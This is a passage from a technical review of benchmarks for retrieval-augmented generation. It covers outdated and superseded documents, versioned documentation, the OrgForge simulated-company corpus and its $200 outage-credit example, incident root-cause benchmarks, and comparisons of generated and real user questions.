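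*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two versions of an agent's memory on 892 real facts that had changed. One kept every statement it had stored, and the other followed a policy about which ones to retain. Both returned the same statement at rank 1 for every test question. Yet when the results had no dates, one language model's accuracy differed by 29.5 points between the two memories, and another's by 65.6. Metrics that only check for the current statement failed to rank the two memories correctly, while a new metric, Contamination@5, succeeded. A company testing its own retriever should therefore also count the outdated documents returned with the right one.

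### Replaced facts, conflicting sources and past dates

The right answer depends on why the documents disagree. If the 60-day policy replaced the 30-day one for purchases from March 1, the answer for a purchase made today is 60 days. For a purchase made in February, it is still 30 days, so the older document is the right one. If the sales handbook and the help page give different periods and nobody has withdrawn either, their dates don't show which is correct, and a good answer reports both.

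A system that always relies on the newest document will answer correctly about a purchase made today but incorrectly about one made in February, when an older version applied. HoH and FRESCO test only for the current fact, so they would not detect this error.

In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) asked questions about past dates, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the subject's Wikipedia page, either from about a year after the date in question or in its latest version. On questions the model had answered correctly from memory, its accuracy was 83% with the earlier page and 76% with the latest, so adding the page caused some wrong answers. Retrieving only the relevant chunks raised accuracy to 92% with the earlier page and 90% with the latest.

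A Wikipedia page usually keeps earlier answers next to the current one. Özer and Yıldız point out that a news article generally gives only the answer that was current when it was published. Company e-mails are more like news articles, so a system has to assemble the history of a fact from several e-mails.

### HoH: old and new versions of Wikipedia articles

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, turned changes in Wikipedia into questions:

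1. A program compares two monthly snapshots of each article, finds the edited sentences and discards edits that plainly change no facts.
2. A small language model, trained on 2,000 sentence pairs that people had checked, picks out the edits that change a fact. It was right 96.8% of the time.
3. A language model writes a question about each change, with both the current answer and the outdated one. The new and old sentences serve as evidence.
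4. Each month the team repeats the process. If a fact changes again, its previous answer joins the outdated ones.

The resulting dataset has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, including current and old versions of the articles. The experiments used a sample of 10,000 questions.

BM25 put a current document in its top five results for 87.1% of the questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Lowering the scores of older documents reduced the figure for outdated documents to 49.5%, but it also reduced the figure for current ones to 70.2%. This is probably because a page can be old and still correct, so penalizing age also removes good evidence.

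In a separate test, each model received seven passages, one of which contained the current answer. The other six were all distractors in one condition, while in the second condition one of the six contained an outdated answer.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 15.9% |
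| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 70.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 4.6% | 54.3% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases the model's answer was some form of "I don't know." A single outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers for all three models, even though the prompt included the current date, each document's last-modified date and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

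The order of the passages also affected the scores. With only the current and the outdated passage in the input, Llama 70B scored 83.9 (correct minus wrong answers, in percentage points) when the newer one came first and 61.0 when it came second. Qwen 7B did better with the newer passage second, scoring 61.5 compared with 7.8 when it came first. A company that sorts its search results by date should test both orders with its model.

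These are old models, and HoH has a shortcut that makes it easier than it looks. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that nearly all of its misleading documents are older than the correct one, so a system can succeed by picking the newest. They built a harder test from 144 questions about changing facts. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

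| Documents in the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With republished old pages and falsified pages as well | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone lowered this newer model's score by only about six points. Pages that answer a slightly different question lowered it further, partly because the team favored ones newer than the correct evidence. At the shop, for example, a recent page about returns in Canada would be newer than the general policy but wouldn't replace it. The republished and falsified pages are less relevant to a company, since few employees put new dates on old policies to mislead.

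Hu and colleagues also traced the errors that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made on the same kind of question with live web search. The models more often answered incorrectly after retrieving the evidence they needed than because they failed to find it. When they had the evidence and still answered incorrectly, it was usually because other documents contradicted it.

### FRESCO: ranking the current passage first

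A reranker could in principle keep outdated text from reaching the language model. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing rerankers do this. It takes facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended, such as a footballer's time at each club, and matches them to Wikipedia revisions from the same periods. It includes a fact only if the summary box in the later revision gives the latest value and the box in an earlier revision gives a different one.

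Templates turn the facts into 7,316 queries. Half explicitly request the most recent value, and the other half imply it by using the present tense. Each query comes with 51 timestamped passages. One contains the current answer, and the other 50 are the closest matches to the query among outdated passages and parts of the current page that don't contain the answer. In a sample of 200 queries, the majority choice of three human checkers matched the benchmark's label 197 times.

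The 19 rerankers had a mean average precision between 24.0 and 66.3 on explicit queries, which mention recency, and between 24.3 and 62.9 on implicit queries, which don't. With one correct passage per query, average precision is 1 divided by that passage's rank. Qwen3-Reranker-8B did best on explicit queries but fell from 66.3 to 58.5 on implicit ones. Several other rerankers did slightly better on implicit queries than on explicit ones. A company should still test its reranker on implicit queries, because an employee who asks about the returns policy will rarely add "the most recent one".

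An and colleagues also emphasize that between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages ranked above the correct one were outdated, which they interpret as a bias toward old but detailed text. This figure is hard to interpret because they don't report what share of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. If 90% were, a reranker that ignored dates would produce a figure of about 90%. The low precision scores are better evidence that rerankers often fail to put current text first.

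Even a good ranking may not be enough for RAG. A GPT-4o reranker put the correct passage in the top five for 98.9% of the explicit queries, but its average precision was only 49.5, so at least half the time some other passage ranked higher. A system that passes the top five passages to the model would often include an outdated answer along with the current one, and that combination caused many of the errors in HoH.

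The team also searched automatically for better reranker instructions. The best one for changing facts raised Qwen3-Reranker-8B's precision on FRESCO from 62.4 to 79.2, and lowered it only from 60.9 to 59.4 on ordinary questions from Natural Questions. TempRALM, a method that adds points for recency, reached 77.8 on FRESCO but fell to 40.3 on Natural Questions. The team had given the Natural Questions passages random dates, which put TempRALM at a disadvantage, but the result does show that a fixed bonus for recency can reduce precision when the date is irrelevant. The new instruction may also help less on other datasets, since the search for it used other FRESCO questions.

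### VersionQA: when the old version is still valid

A document can still be correct after a newer version replaces it. A programmer running an old release of Node.js, for example, needs the manual for that release. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) introduced their own retrieval system and VersionQA, a benchmark that tests how systems handle such cases. The original benchmark had 100 questions about 34 files. The revised version has 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about legislation.

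A typical question asks for the stability level of a function in Node.js version 15.14.0. An ordinary search returns nearly identical passages from versions 14, 15 and 16 that list different levels. Other questions ask which versions exist or in which version something changed.

VersionRAG labels every chunk with its document and version, works out which version the question concerns, and searches only there. It also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores a description of each change. The team removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results on the software questions with GPT-5.4-mini:

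| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vector search | 40.5% |
| Vector search with a filter for document and version | 85.5% |
| VersionRAG without the stored changes | 86.1% |
| VersionRAG | 94.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from a simple filter, so a company whose documents already have reliable version labels could get much of the benefit without a new retrieval system.

The stored changes help answer questions about facts that no document states. The documentation for Python 3.13 describes a setting called PYTHON_PRESITE, and the documentation for 3.12 doesn't mention it. A passage from the 3.13 documentation proves that the setting exists in that version, but not that it is new. Without the stored changes, accuracy on such questions fell from 86% to 59%, and most of the failures were confident wrong answers. The same problem would arise if someone asked when the returns period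 went from 30 to 60 days and the archive held only the two policies.

Archives often have gaps, so the team also tested the system after deleting some versions. With 26% of the versions left, it named the exact version in which a change occurred only 19.6% of the time, but 85.0% of its answers were as precise as the remaining documents allowed. Questions about legislation were harder than those about software. Across four models, ordinary search correctly answered between 20.7% and 26.0% of the legal questions, and VersionRAG between 67.6% and 74.8%.

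Language models wrote the reference answers, but a manual check of 120 found only 1.7% wrong, far too few to explain gaps of this size. The main doubt is whether the result applies to ordinary company files, because VersionQA's documents have clear version labels in a fixed order and many of its questions name the version. Huwiler and colleagues note that their system can't yet handle a question about what changed in a given quarter, because it would have to convert dates into versions. An employee's question about meals on a trip in August would require the same conversion.

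### CRAG: fast-changing facts in a frozen collection

Flynt's complaint that benchmarks use static Wikipedia-style passages doesn't fit CRAG, which is older than all three of these benchmarks. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, wrote 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general topics, and sorted them by how quickly the answers change:

| How fast the answer changes | Questions | Share |
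|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 437 | 10% |
| Fast-changing | 564 | 13% |
| Slow-changing | 1,007 | 23% |
| Static | 2,401 | 54% |

For each question, the team saved up to 50 pages from a web search. They also provided a simulated database with 2.6 million entities. For the two fastest-changing categories, they took these snapshots while writing the questions. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (2024) explains that each question also has a "query time", so its reference answer stays correct. Systems were much less accurate on facts that change faster.

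CRAG's questions are therefore a counterexample, but its document collection is frozen. A system has to find the value for a given moment. It never has to detect that a document in its index has gone out of date, and CRAG doesn't label which pages are outdated. All but three of the real-time questions are about finance, where the answer is often a share price. A company would normally look up a figure like that in a database.

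*ChurnBench* (2026) goes further by changing several company-style sources after a system builds its index and before it is tested. But live data makes a benchmark harder to maintain. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers for their web-search test and found that 86% of the errors arose because the facts or the supporting pages had since changed.

### What a date can and can't tell a model

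The simplest remedy is to show the model each document's date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this on 317 cases where official guidance had been reversed, drawn from medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms.

The first experiment gave models a single outdated document on questions they had answered correctly without one. The document changed 30% of the correct answers for Llama and 37% for Qwen. When the models were instructed to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test with GPT-5.5, one outdated document changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The danger may be greater with private company facts, because the model has no memorized correct answer that could keep it from accepting the outdated document.

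In a follow-up test on 50 of the reversals, the document and question stayed the same and only the supposed date of the question changed. The guidance was still valid on the earlier date but not on the later one. Changing the date alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on whether the information was given as a sentence or a table. Smaller models improved less.

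Dates have a weak effect partly because a date alone can't show whether a document has been replaced. A policy from 2019 may still be in force in 2026. Dates are more useful when the model has several documents to compare, but the model may then rely on them too much. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. The most useful thing for a company to record is when a document stopped being valid and what replaced it.

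### LayerRAG-Bench: current and superseded company policies

*LayerRAG-Bench* more closely resembles company files. Its 160 documents are the current and superseded versions of 80 simulated policies on matters such as returns, leave and security. The standard retriever matches keywords, predicts which business area the question belongs to, and favors documents whose status and year mark them as current. It ranked the right document first for 89.6% of the tasks. Without the preference for current documents, this fell to 48.3%, roughly what choosing at random between two nearly identical versions would give. This is the clearest evidence here that ranking by relevance isn't enough to identify the valid policy.

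The remedy depends on accurate document metadata. When the test used corrupted metadata, the standard retriever ranked the right document first only 55.4% of the time.

In the "stale index" condition, all nine models had a success rate of zero. No model could have scored higher, because the current document was missing and the scoring counted a refusal as a failure. The result therefore can't show how models handle outdated text.

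The abstract also reports "substantial false positives under stale and wrong-session evidence", meaning wrong answers that the retrieved text supports. The results support this claim only for the wrong-session condition, in which the system received data from another session and 77.6% of the answers were grounded but wrong. With the stale index, only 0.7% were (15 of 2,160). In the paper's example of a stale index, the model gives no usable answer, and the low figure suggests that this was the usual outcome. One possible reason is that the documents included information about their status. A policy page that nobody has marked as replaced would lack this information, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models often follow outdated text.

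### Encyclopedia revisions and company records

Wikipedia revisions are a good test of whether a system can choose between two nearly identical texts when the dates are reliable. Some companies have this problem, for instance when a folder contains five dated copies of one contract. Wikipedia revisions are a much poorer stand-in for a change that someone announces in a chat or an e-mail.

When an editor updates a Wikipedia article, the new value replaces the old one and the article gets a later date. A company, however, may raise its meal allowance by e-mail without changing the policy page. The e-mail may not mention the page and may be worded quite differently, which makes a search less likely to confuse the two but more likely to miss the e-mail altogether. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since HoH's outdated text comes mainly from earlier versions of the same article,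 whereas real outdated information comes from many sources.

Document dates can also be misleading in a company. If someone corrects a typo on the travel policy page in September, its last-modified date will be later than the July e-mail's. A system that prefers the newest document will then answer $50, which is wrong for August. FRESCO avoids this problem because Wikidata records when each fact became true, and the team checked that the page agreed.

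Simulated company documents only partly fill the gap. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds formerly correct values to DRBench's files and ensures that no label such as "archived" identifies them as outdated. But the correct documents are at most three months old and the outdated ones at least six, so a system can still tell them apart by date.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) removes that shortcut for some questions. Its corpus has four versions of each of 60 company policies, plus 18 Slack messages that look like fresh updates but wrongly contradict the policies. The correct answer is always the latest official version, so a system could do well on these questions by trusting policy pages over chat. The same rule would fail on the meal allowance, where the e-mail is right and the page is wrong.

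The correct choice in both cases depends on whether the sender had the authority to change the policy. The date and the application don't show this, and none of the benchmarks in this section tests it directly.

A company can write such a test from changes it already knows about. Each question should come in two forms, one for a date before the change and one for a date after. A few questions should involve a message from someone who was simply mistaken.

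## OrgForge: incidents that leave traces in many systems

Questions about an outage are harder to write than questions about a changed policy. One person can know both the old rule and the new one, but for an outage someone has to establish what failed, which customers noticed and what it cost, and each part may be in a different department's records. A simulator avoids this problem by deciding what happened before any documents are written. WinSyn does this with hidden diaries generated by a language model. In OrgForge (Flynt, March 2026), an ordinary program makes most of these decisions, and language models write the documents.

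OrgForge's records run from the server alert to the customer's invoice, a range that HERB, WinSyn and EnterpriseRAG-Bench don't cover. But Flynt's paper doesn't test any RAG system on these records, and the benchmarks that do test systems on incidents don't include invoices.

### How an event becomes a document

If a language model writes a ticket, a wiki page and an invoice separately, it may give three different causes for the same outage. OrgForge is meant to prevent this by keeping a record of the facts outside the model. Activities go through four steps:

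1. Proposal: language models that play the departments read the state of the company and propose activities for the day. Engineering plans first, and the other departments react to its plan.
2. Validation: the program checks every proposal against fixed rules. For example, everyone involved must be an employee or a known contact, and the staff can't hold a celebration while the company's computer systems are in poor health.
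3. Event log: the program records each significant action with its time, the people involved and the facts. This log is the answer key.
4. Artifact: a language model receives the relevant facts and writes the message, ticket or page.

The program itself determines when outages happen, who is on call and which customers an outage affects. It also keeps a clock for each employee, so that no reply is timestamped earlier than the message it answers.

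The models also decide whether a code review approves a change and whether a customer's reply has moved a sale forward, so Flynt's claim that they "generate only surface prose" is slightly too strong. For a review, the model returns its decision in a separate field. The program acts on that field whatever the text says, so a friendly review can still reject the change.

With the same settings and random seed, OrgForge produces the same outages, departures and customer e-mails, though the wording differs. A new seed should produce new incidents, so a team could replace a test whose answers had leaked into training data.

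### Sixty days at a simulated company

The published run covers 60 days at a company with 41 employees and eight customers. It has 11 incidents and these documents:

| Artifact | Count |
|---|---|
| Slack threads | 3,158 |
| E-mails | 552 |
| Wiki pages | 474 |
| Jira tickets | 328 |
| Meeting transcripts | 193 |
| Pull requests | 53 |
| Monitoring alerts | 11 |
| Customer support tickets | 8 |
| Invoices | 8 |
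| Sales records | 2 |
| Customer surveys | 1 |
| Total | 4,788 |

The support tickets, invoices and sales records make up only 0.4% of the corpus. It has only eight invoices, so a benchmark could ask at most eight separate questions about why a customer received a credit, and a single answer would change the score by 12.5 points. Testing such questions properly would require a longer run or more customers.

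The internal records offer much more material. Flynt estimates that about 70% of the decisions made in meetings appear only in the transcript. A question about one of these should be harder than a question that a wiki page answers, because the decision has to be found within a conversation. The log also labels 357 chats as off-topic, so an evaluator can count how often a retriever returns them.

OrgForge's published run is about the size at which BM25 and a file-searching agent scored nearly the same in the EnterpriseRAG-Bench scaling study. A comparison of search methods on it may therefore not hold for an archive a hundred times as large.

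### Why does the invoice carry a $200 credit?

Flynt's main example follows one outage through the whole company. At 09:15 on day 8, a cluster of Redis database servers splits, and the program lowers its measure of system health from 85 to 42. It then looks up which customers depend on Redis and finds Acme Corp, and the consequences spread from there:

| When | Record | Part of the answer |
|---|---|---|
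| Day 8, 09:16 | Alert in a Slack channel | A system failed that morning |
| Day 8, 09:18 | Acme's support ticket, raised to "urgent" | Acme's case was serious |
| Day 8, 09:20 | Acme's contract renewal, flagged "at risk" in the sales system | The outage threatened a sale |
| Day 8, 11:42 | Complaint by e-mail | The outage affected Acme |
| Day 9 | Engineers' report on the wiki | Redis was the cause |
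| After the simulation | Invoice | Acme got $200 back, for two days at 2% |

The outage ends at 23:32 on day 10, after 62.3 hours. Acme pays $60,000 a year, and its terms give it 2% of a month's revenue for each calendar day of an outage after the first:

Monthly revenue = $60,000 / 12 = $5,000

Days that count = 3 − 1 = 2

Credit = $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200

The credit depends on the exact times of the outage. If an outage of the same length had begun half an hour later, it would have run past midnight into a fourth day, and the credit would have been $300.

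Flynt expects a system to retrieve at least three of these records, not counting the sales flag. A system that found only the invoice and the complaint could report that Acme was unhappy about an outage but would have to guess what had failed.

The example also doesn't identify any listed document containing the rule that the first day doesn't count. That rule would normally be in the contract, but OrgForge's list of document types doesn't include contracts. A system could find every record in the table and still be unable to explain why an outage that touched three days earned two days' credit. The first-day rule may well be an instance of what *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about a company's business data, calls "hidden knowledge," meaning outside facts that a question depends on.

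The dates also conflict. The engineers' report is from day 9, but the outage ended on day 10, so the report couldn't give the outage's full length. This may just be a slip in the example, but consistent dates are one of the simulator's main selling points.

The question's difficulty also depends on whether the documents share an incident number. The event log links every record to the incident that caused it. If the invoice includes the incident number, a keyword search may find the engineers' report immediately. Otherwise, the system has to connect the two documents by customer and date.

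### When a customer didn't write

OrgForge can also support questions about things that didn't happen. In a real company, an empty search for complaints from a customer could mean that the customer never complained, that the search missed the e-mail or that someone deleted it. In OrgForge, a customer writes only when a rule triggers an e-mail, for instance when an outage hits software the customer depends on or when its contract is up for renewal within 60 days. If no rule applies, the program sends nothing, which Flynt calls "verified absence".

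If a customer depends on Kafka and PostgreSQL and an outage affects only Redis, the log shows that the customer had no reason to complain and didn't. The right answer to "Did they complain about it?" is therefore a firm no, whereas the right answer to an ordinary unanswerable question is that the records don't contain the answer. The log also marks each e-mail that the company ignored, about 15% of the total.

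One of Flynt's sample questions asks which customers were affected by the day 8 outage but never contacted support. Under the published rules, every affected customer complains, so the answer would be "none" unless an e-mail doesn't count as contacting support. The simulator would be more useful if it let some affected customers stay silent, as some real customers do.

The guarantee also covers only the log. A model writing a Slack thread could still invent a phone call from a customer, and the corpus would then contain evidence for a wrong answer. Whether this happens depends on how closely the models stick to the facts they receive.

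### Do the documents agree with the log?

Flynt tested this on ten incidents, with about 20 OrgForge documents for each. For comparison, a model wrote five documents from a short brief in two ways. In the "chained" version, it could see the earlier documents while writing the next. In the "parallel" version, it wrote each document from the brief alone.

| Measure | OrgForge | Chained | Parallel |
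|---|---|---|---|
| Entity agreement | 0.9920 | 0.8498 | 0.6469 |
| Fidelity to the facts | 0.9962 | 0.5396 | 0.5315 |

Entity agreement concerns the people, software components and ticket numbers that the documents mention. Fidelity combines three measures:

Fidelity = 0.35 × (expected names found) + 0.45 × (facts supported) + 0.20 × (numbers matched)

Chaining made the documents agree with each other much more often but hardly changed their fidelity, which differed by 0.008, far less than the margin of error. Flynt calls this "consistent hallucination", where the model makes up a cause in one document and then, with that document as input, repeats it in later ones. Such a corpus would look reliable to anyone who only checked whether its documents agreed.

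This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't prove it. Leaving out a name or a fact also lowers a document's fidelity, so a score of 0.54 could come from omissions as well as inventions. The experiment shows that agreement between documents is poor evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often the model made something up.

The harm from an invented detail that several documents repeat depends on where the reference answers come from. Part of EnterpriseRAG-Bench used a form of chaining, in which a model could open finished documents while writing new ones. The questions for that part come from the documents themselves, so if every document repeats an invented cause, that cause becomes the correct answer. If the answers came from a separate log, a system that read the documents correctly would lose points for giving the invented cause.

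OrgForge's own scores are less impressive than they look, because its entity agreement of 0.9920 can't be compared with the other two figures. Entity agreement is the share of mentioned names that match the log. The other two figures measure how much pairs of documents overlap, so they can be compared with each other. Suppose a ticket mentions Redis, Ana and Ben, a wiki page mentions Redis and Carla, and all the names match the log. The two documents would score 1 for entity agreement but 0.25 for overlap, because they share one name out of four.

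Flynt acknowledges that the comparison is uneven but argues that this puts OrgForge at a disadvantage, because 20 documents form far more pairs than five do. That would be true only if OrgForge's score came from pairs, but according to a note to the results, it came from a comparison with the log.

The fidelity scores use one formula, but OrgForge is scored against its event log and the others against the brief. OrgForge also puts the exact facts for each document into the prompt, so a score near 1 mostly shows that a model can copy facts it has just received. The number check accepts errors of up to 15%, so "70 hours" would pass for 62.3. The experiment covered tickets, chats, pull requests and wiki pages, including the engineers' reports, but not the invoices, support tickets or customers' e-mails that set OrgForge apart.

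### First scores on OrgForge's records

The companion paper with RAG scores doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest thing is a post in *New Benchmark Dataset*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, announcing a benchmark called EpistemicBench. Its three kinds of task require an agent to answer using only what a particular employee could have known at the time, to trace a chain of causes in the right order, or to show that something didn't happen by searching the places where evidence of it would be.

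The main score penalizes an agent for looking at records that the employee couldn't see:

Adjusted score = combined score × (1 − violation rate)²

An agent with a combined score of 0.60 that broke the rules 10% of the time would get 0.60 × 0.81 = 0.49. The combined score depends on both the agent's answer and how it searched, and the search counts for 60% to 70% of the score on two of the three tasks.

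| Model | No documents | All documents | Only what the employee could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.551 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.395 | 0.507 | 0.540 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.538 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.428 | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.339 | 0.400 | 0.389 |

The post concludes that access limits helped every model except Qwen, but with a sample of 78, gaps as small as Claude's 0.003 are too small to be meaningful. The first column also probably measures something different, since a model without documents has no search to grade. The clearest result is that, with access limits in place, the models searched between 82.7% and 94.4% of the places they should have before concluding that something hadn't happened.

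The post doesn't break down the main scores by task, so it gives no figure for tracing causes. The models tested are also well behind current ones. How often a system can explain a credit like Acme's is still unknown.

### Incident benchmarks from software operations

Researchers in software operations have tested language models on incidents for longer, but on the narrower task of root-cause analysis, or finding which part of a computer system failed first and why.

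*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. The evidence is 68 GB of logs, measurements such as processor load, and traces that show how requests moved between components. A typical question gives a 30-minute window and asks for the failed component, the reason, the start time or some combination. An answer scores only if every requested item is right. The best model in the paper, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the cases with an agent built for the task.

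That figure is long out of date. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.9% for GPT-5.5 and 46.1% for GLM-5.2, both running in Codex. In one failure it describes, an agent blamed the network-error count that had jumped the most. An engineer on that system would have known this count is always erratic. The real cause was an overloaded processor, whose readings had changed much less.

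Bad test cases also explain some of the low scores in this field. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened 542 cases from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and its successor, and rejected 194, including 56 with no sign of the fault in the data. It then tested systems on 90 of the remaining cases. The task was easier than OpenRCA's, because a system only had to name a component at fault. Three simple setups that let the model choose its own steps averaged between 65% and 77%, and stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra scored up to 87%. Five published agents, which fix part of the investigation in advance, averaged between 16% and 53%. Some of them never looked at the log line or the service that would have given the answer.

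A system can name the right component without understanding the incident. For *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused the faults in 500 cases so they could label every step from the fault to the visible symptom. Eleven models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases on average, but connected it to the symptom by a valid path in only 61.5%, so about a fifth of the partly correct answers had no sound explanation. The models found the complete set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. The same distinction would matter for Acme's credit, because an account manager needs to know that an outage occurred and also that it affected this customer and triggered this clause. *DataTrace* (2026) applies a similar standard to faulty data, where a system has to locate the defective item and also earns points for its evidence and reasoning.

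Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built *CloudIR-Bench* from 950 public incident reports, written by engineers, from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause. A model receives a summary of the symptoms and has to write the cause and the fix. In one case, Gmail delivered messages late because of a routine configuration change. The symptoms don't distinguish this from a hardware fault, so the model can only make an informed guess.

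The results are hard to interpret because the benchmark scores how closely a model's text matches the real explanation in wording and meaning. Tran and colleagues warn that a prediction can score well while naming the wrong cause. On the measure of meaning, GPT-4.1's explanations of the cause scored higher than those of the newer GPT-5.2 for all five cloud systems. On one measure of wording, the top-scoring model for four of the five had only 8 billion parameters. These rankings are more likely to reflect style than skill at diagnosis. Retrieving the five most similar past incidents raised the similarity in meaning slightly, but that doesn't show that the models named the right cause more often.

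*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) has the design closest to OrgForge's. A language model turns a real incident report into a structured plan of a system and its failure, and a program writes the logs from that plan. Each of the 90 tasks has about 56,000 log lines and requires a full account of the incident, with evidence. The best of the 14 models reconstructed the overall story well but were weaker at explaining how the failure developed and at supporting their statements. They were also slow and expensive, and open-weight models did much worse.

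In any simulator with a hidden answer key, the plan may include a fault that never shows up in the logs, and a system would then lose points for not knowing something it couldn't see. Iakovlev and colleagues therefore instructed the model that writes the reference answers to include only what the logs reveal. They also found that work accepted after a single automatic check often failed later ones, so they required several passes in a row.

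| Part of the trail | OpenRCA | CloudIR-Bench | SLS-Bench | OrgForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine data | Measurements, logs, traces | None | Simulated logs | Simulated measurements and alerts |
| Engineers' account | None | Real, without the cause | None given to the model | Simulated |
| Effect on customers | None | Separate field in 411 of 950 reports | None as separate records | Simulated tickets and complaints |
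| Sales and billing | None | None | None | Simulated |

None of the three operations benchmarks covers the commercial effects of an outage, such as billing. A company can learn something from them about helping its engineers repair an outage, particularly from OpenRCA and its successor, but they give little guidance on helping account managers explain the outage to customers.

### Are scattered incidents harder?

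Each extra record an incident leaves is one more that a search can miss, but it can also be one more chance to find the cause, so more traces don't necessarily make an incident harder to explain. In Bi and colleagues' set of machine-data cases, the 17 with all four kinds of data were the hardest for the simple setups, which scored between 52% and 71% on them. One of those setups scored 95.6% on the ten cases with only measurements. But the 17 cases come from just two datasets, so something else about those datasets could explain the lower scores. In the tests on HERB's project histories, the number of record types had only a weak effect, and only when search wasn't the bottleneck.

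A proper test would keep the incident the same and change only where the evidence is. OrgForge suits this because its log doesn't depend on the documents. A researcher could put the cause, the customer's complaint and the credit on one wiki page, then spread them over three applications, and ask the same question both times.

A company can run a simpler version of this test on its own credits and refunds. The people who handled ten or twenty of them write down why each was given, and the system answers the same question with access to every relevant application. The company then removes one application at a time and repeats the test. If the answers are just as good without the engineers' reports, either the questions don't need those reports or the system wasn't using them.

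## Generated questions compared with questions from real users

HERB, WinSyn and EnterpriseRAG-Bench all use records written by language models and questions generated by models or templates. A company that picks a system by its score on one of these benchmarks assumes that it would also do best on its own employees' questions. Few studies have tested that assumption. The most useful ones compare how the same systems perform on generated and real questions.

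### Measuring whether two tests agree

A small example shows how to calculate Kendall's tau, which the TREC organizers used to compare rankings. Suppose a company tests four systems on both kinds of question:

| System | Correct, real questions | Correct, generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 88% |
| B | 58% | 91% |
| C | 51% | 84% |
| D | 40% | 79% |

Four systems form six pairs. The tests agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on A and B:

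tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs) = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67

If the two orders were exact opposites, tau would be −1. The generated questions are clearly easier here, but that doesn't lower tau, which depends only on the order of the systems. Tau also gives every pair of systems the same weight, although a buyer cares most about A and B. With so few systems, a high tau can easily occur by chance. Four systems have 24 possible orders, and four of those have a tau of 0.67 or higher with any given order, so a random ranking would reach 0.67 one time in six.

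### Retrieval settings and language models

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compares rankings in this way on four datasets. Two of them, SQuAD and ASQA, draw on Wikipedia, and ASQA consists of ambiguous questions that need long answers. The other two come from assistants that the software company Pega uses internally, one for product documentation and one for sales material. These contain 94 and 99 questions from real users, and experts corrected the assistants' replies to produce reference answers. For each of the four datasets, GPT-4o also wrote 100 questions and answers from individual documents.

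The first experiment kept the language model fixed and varied how much text the retriever supplied: one chunk, up to five, up to ten, or ten regardless of how poorly they matched. These are the average values of tau between the human and generated questions:

| Metric | Average tau |
|---|---|
| BLEU (word sequences shared with the reference answer) | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference answer | 0.67 |
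| Context precision (whether useful chunks rank first, according to an LLM judge) | 0.08 |

The agreement on the first three metrics is limited evidence that generated questions can stand in for real ones. More text usually produced better answers on both kinds of question, and a pattern that simple is easy to reproduce. All four setups also used the same embedding model, so the experiment doesn't show whether generated questions can be used to choose between BM25 and dense retrieval.

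The figure for context precision is low because the generated questions were easier. On those, the top chunk was usually enough, and all four setups scored high. On most of the human sets, the setup with one chunk did clearly worse. Systems also scored lower overall on the human questions, which tended to be vaguer. For example, one human question from ASQA is how many state parks Virginia has, which depends on the year, while one generated question is which award an actor won at a particular film festival.

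The second experiment fixed the retrieval settings and compared five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The rankings differed substantially, and tau was low or negative for several combinations of dataset and metric. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, which could favor models with a similar style. But the rankings also disagreed on faithfulness and answer relevance, which don't use reference answers, so the questions must also affect the rankings.

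These models are old, and with about 100 questions per set, some of the disagreement could be due to chance. The human sets also have a stylistic bias, since Pega's reference answers began as a model's output. Still, a company choosing a language model has little reason to trust simple generated questions like these.

### Generated questions and students' questions

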